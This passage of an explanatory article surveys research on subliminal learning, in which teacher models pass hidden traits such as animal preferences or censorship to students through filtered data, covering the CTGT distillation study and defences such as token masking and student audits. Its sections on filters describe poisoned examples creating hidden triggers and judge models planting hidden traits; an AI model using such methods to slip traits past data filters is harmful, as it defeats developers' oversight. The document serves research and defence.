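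Blank and colleagues propose that traits pass through filtered data because a trait prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. The vector might make the model talk about cats, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as slightly changing which numbers it tends to write. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the side effects, and a student with the same internals can best reproduce those by learning the vector. When the researchers removed the vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

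To test the explanation across models, they measured whether adding a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict numbers written under that trait. The vector generally helped when the model had written the numbers itself, but adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This evidence is indirect because the test didn't train a student on another model's numbers.

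One experiment did find transfer between different base models. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, an OLMo base model called itself Claude in 52.8% of answers after fine-tuning on responses from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8% after fine-tuning on human responses to the same kind of prompts. Responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little such effect. The responses were ordinary prose, though, and OLMo may have already learned to associate Claude's style with Claude in its earlier training. If so, different starting weights would not prevent this kind of transfer.

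### The CTGT study

On July 29, 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT published a more practical test. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model, at financial reasoning, and then checked whether the student had also picked up DeepSeek's tendency to avoid topics sensitive in China. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, described the study in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

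The test had 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair concerned China and the other was a close equivalent, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four language models scored how fully each answer dealt with the facts, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ones. Penligent gives the results as avoidance scores, where 0 is a complete answer and 100 a complete evasion:

| Model | China-related | Matched prompt | Gap |
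|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The gap of the student taught by DeepSeek changed by 1.8 points, in the opposite direction from the teacher. Gorlla puts every student within 1 point of its base, which does not quite match that figure. A second student, taught only by GPT-OSS-120B, had a gap of +0.26. Neither student's change was statistically significant.

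The test could have missed a small transfer. Gorlla reports that the teacher's gap is about 7 standard deviations from chance, so one standard deviation is roughly 6.5 points. If the students' gaps were as noisy, a conventional test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of about 18 points, or 40% of the teacher's gap, and would often miss a smaller one. The students answered both kinds of prompt much more fully than the teacher, so their scores probably varied less and the test was probably more sensitive, but Gorlla gives no confidence interval to confirm this. The study is therefore good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against a slight change.

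The training also gave the trait little chance to pass. DeepSeek wrote only a short hint at the first mistake in the student's own reasoning, and the student trained on about the next 100 tokens of its own continuation. There were 176 such examples, compared with 10,000 in the number experiments, and none concerned China. The version of GPT-OSS-120B that wrote its own hints did about as well at finance as the one taught by DeepSeek. This suggests that DeepSeek added little skill, so it is not surprising that it passed on no censorship.

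Different base models, short hints and a small dataset could each explain why the censorship did not transfer, and CTGT did not vary them separately. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* notes that the study covers only one pair of models and does not establish why. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese base model next.

### Which tokens carry the trait

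A teacher that prefers wolves writes mostly the same numbers it would have written without that preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues that traces the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving these out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer. Schrodi and colleagues also found that the trait still passed when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled. Tokens are entangled when making one more likely, such as "owl", also makes another more likely, such as "087", and an earlier explanation attributed the transfer to this link.

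Masking divergence tokens is hard to use as a defence, because finding them requires knowing which traits to compare. Masking can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, with no teacher. By leaving selected numbers out of the loss, they could change which animal a model named as its favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe.

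### When transfer fails

Subliminal learning does not appear reliably in open-weight language models. Nief and colleagues did not find it when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a LoRA, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. In Llama 3.1, Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning, but Blank and colleagues did find it with LoRA.

Whether a preference shows up can also depend on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained students with a ChatGPT prompt, up to 97.9% of the students' answers mentioned wolves under the same prompt, but at most 1.0% did under Qwen's. A developer who tests a student with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a strong preference. The model also probably mentions wolves more under the ChatGPT prompt in general, which would explain the rates of 15% to 20% in the table above without partial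 transfer. Students trained with no system prompt scored about the same under that prompt.

Some traits don't pass to the student. Among 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that students acquired a preference mainly when adding the corresponding steering vector to the original model could produce it directly. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training produced the preference. The result also depended on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam, the usual choice, but did not pass on the preference.

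The effect is still not safe to ignore, because LoRA with Adam is a common way to fine-tune models with little compute. Cloud and colleagues also found their most consistent results in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

Liminal training, a method meant to prevent trait transfer, has had mixed results. It keeps the student's outputs close to its original ones early in training, then gradually loosens that constraint. Earlier work found that it suppressed traits in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it only lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 49.0%. The student learned more slowly at first, then caught up as the constraint weakened.

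### What this means for filters

A filter on content can remove a teacher's statements about its trait, but not the model-specific patterns in everything else it writes.

Checking the teacher's answers for correctness doesn't help much, because a preference for wolves doesn't cause mistakes in arithmetic. Using true labels to correct the teacher has the same weakness, because there is no error to correct. There is also no clear reason for a confidence threshold to work. In Nief and colleagues' tests, a preference for cats passed best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, while a preference for eagles passed best when the teacher chose tokens more randomly.

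Rules that select tokens could in principle strengthen the transfer of a trait. If the student is a copy of the teacher without the trait, the two should disagree most at the divergence tokens, so a rule that trains on the largest disagreements would concentrate the trait's signal. Dropping those tokens should weaken the signal but would also discard the teacher's most useful corrections. No trial has measured either effect.

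A language model used as the filter can also be a source of traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge model, and still acquired the judge's hidden trait. Blank and colleagues also cite a method that gives a student a new bias only by choosing which existing examples it trains on. A filter that checks each dataset separately can miss how the datasets interact. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that poisoned examples with little effect alone could create a hidden trigger when combined with clean ones.

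Developers can test the finished student instead. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared students' next-token probabilities with those of control students. When the trait was a preference for one token, the comparison ranked that token among the five most suspicious for all 32 students in the main test. For a student trained to be sycophantic, the comparison showed something unusual but found no token whose removal fixed it.

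### Preferences and factual errors

Ordinary mistakes, however, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, pass to students through visibly wrong targets, even if the student and teacher started from different weights. Anyone who knows the right answer can find and remove those targets. Even the planted "tha", which passed almost completely to NanoGPT students, was visible in the teacher's outputs.

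None of these experiments tested whether a single false fact can pass through unrelated numbers. If Blank and colleagues are right that a trait passes when one steering vector can express it, a general disposition, such as a favourite animal or a hostile attitude, is more likely to pass than an isolated belief. But the digit classifier experiment shows that detailed knowledge can pass too, at least in a small network trained on the teacher's exact outputs. A teacher that misread every crossed 7 might well pass that error on through its three meaningless outputs. Nobody has yet checked whether such students repeat their teachers' particular mistakes.
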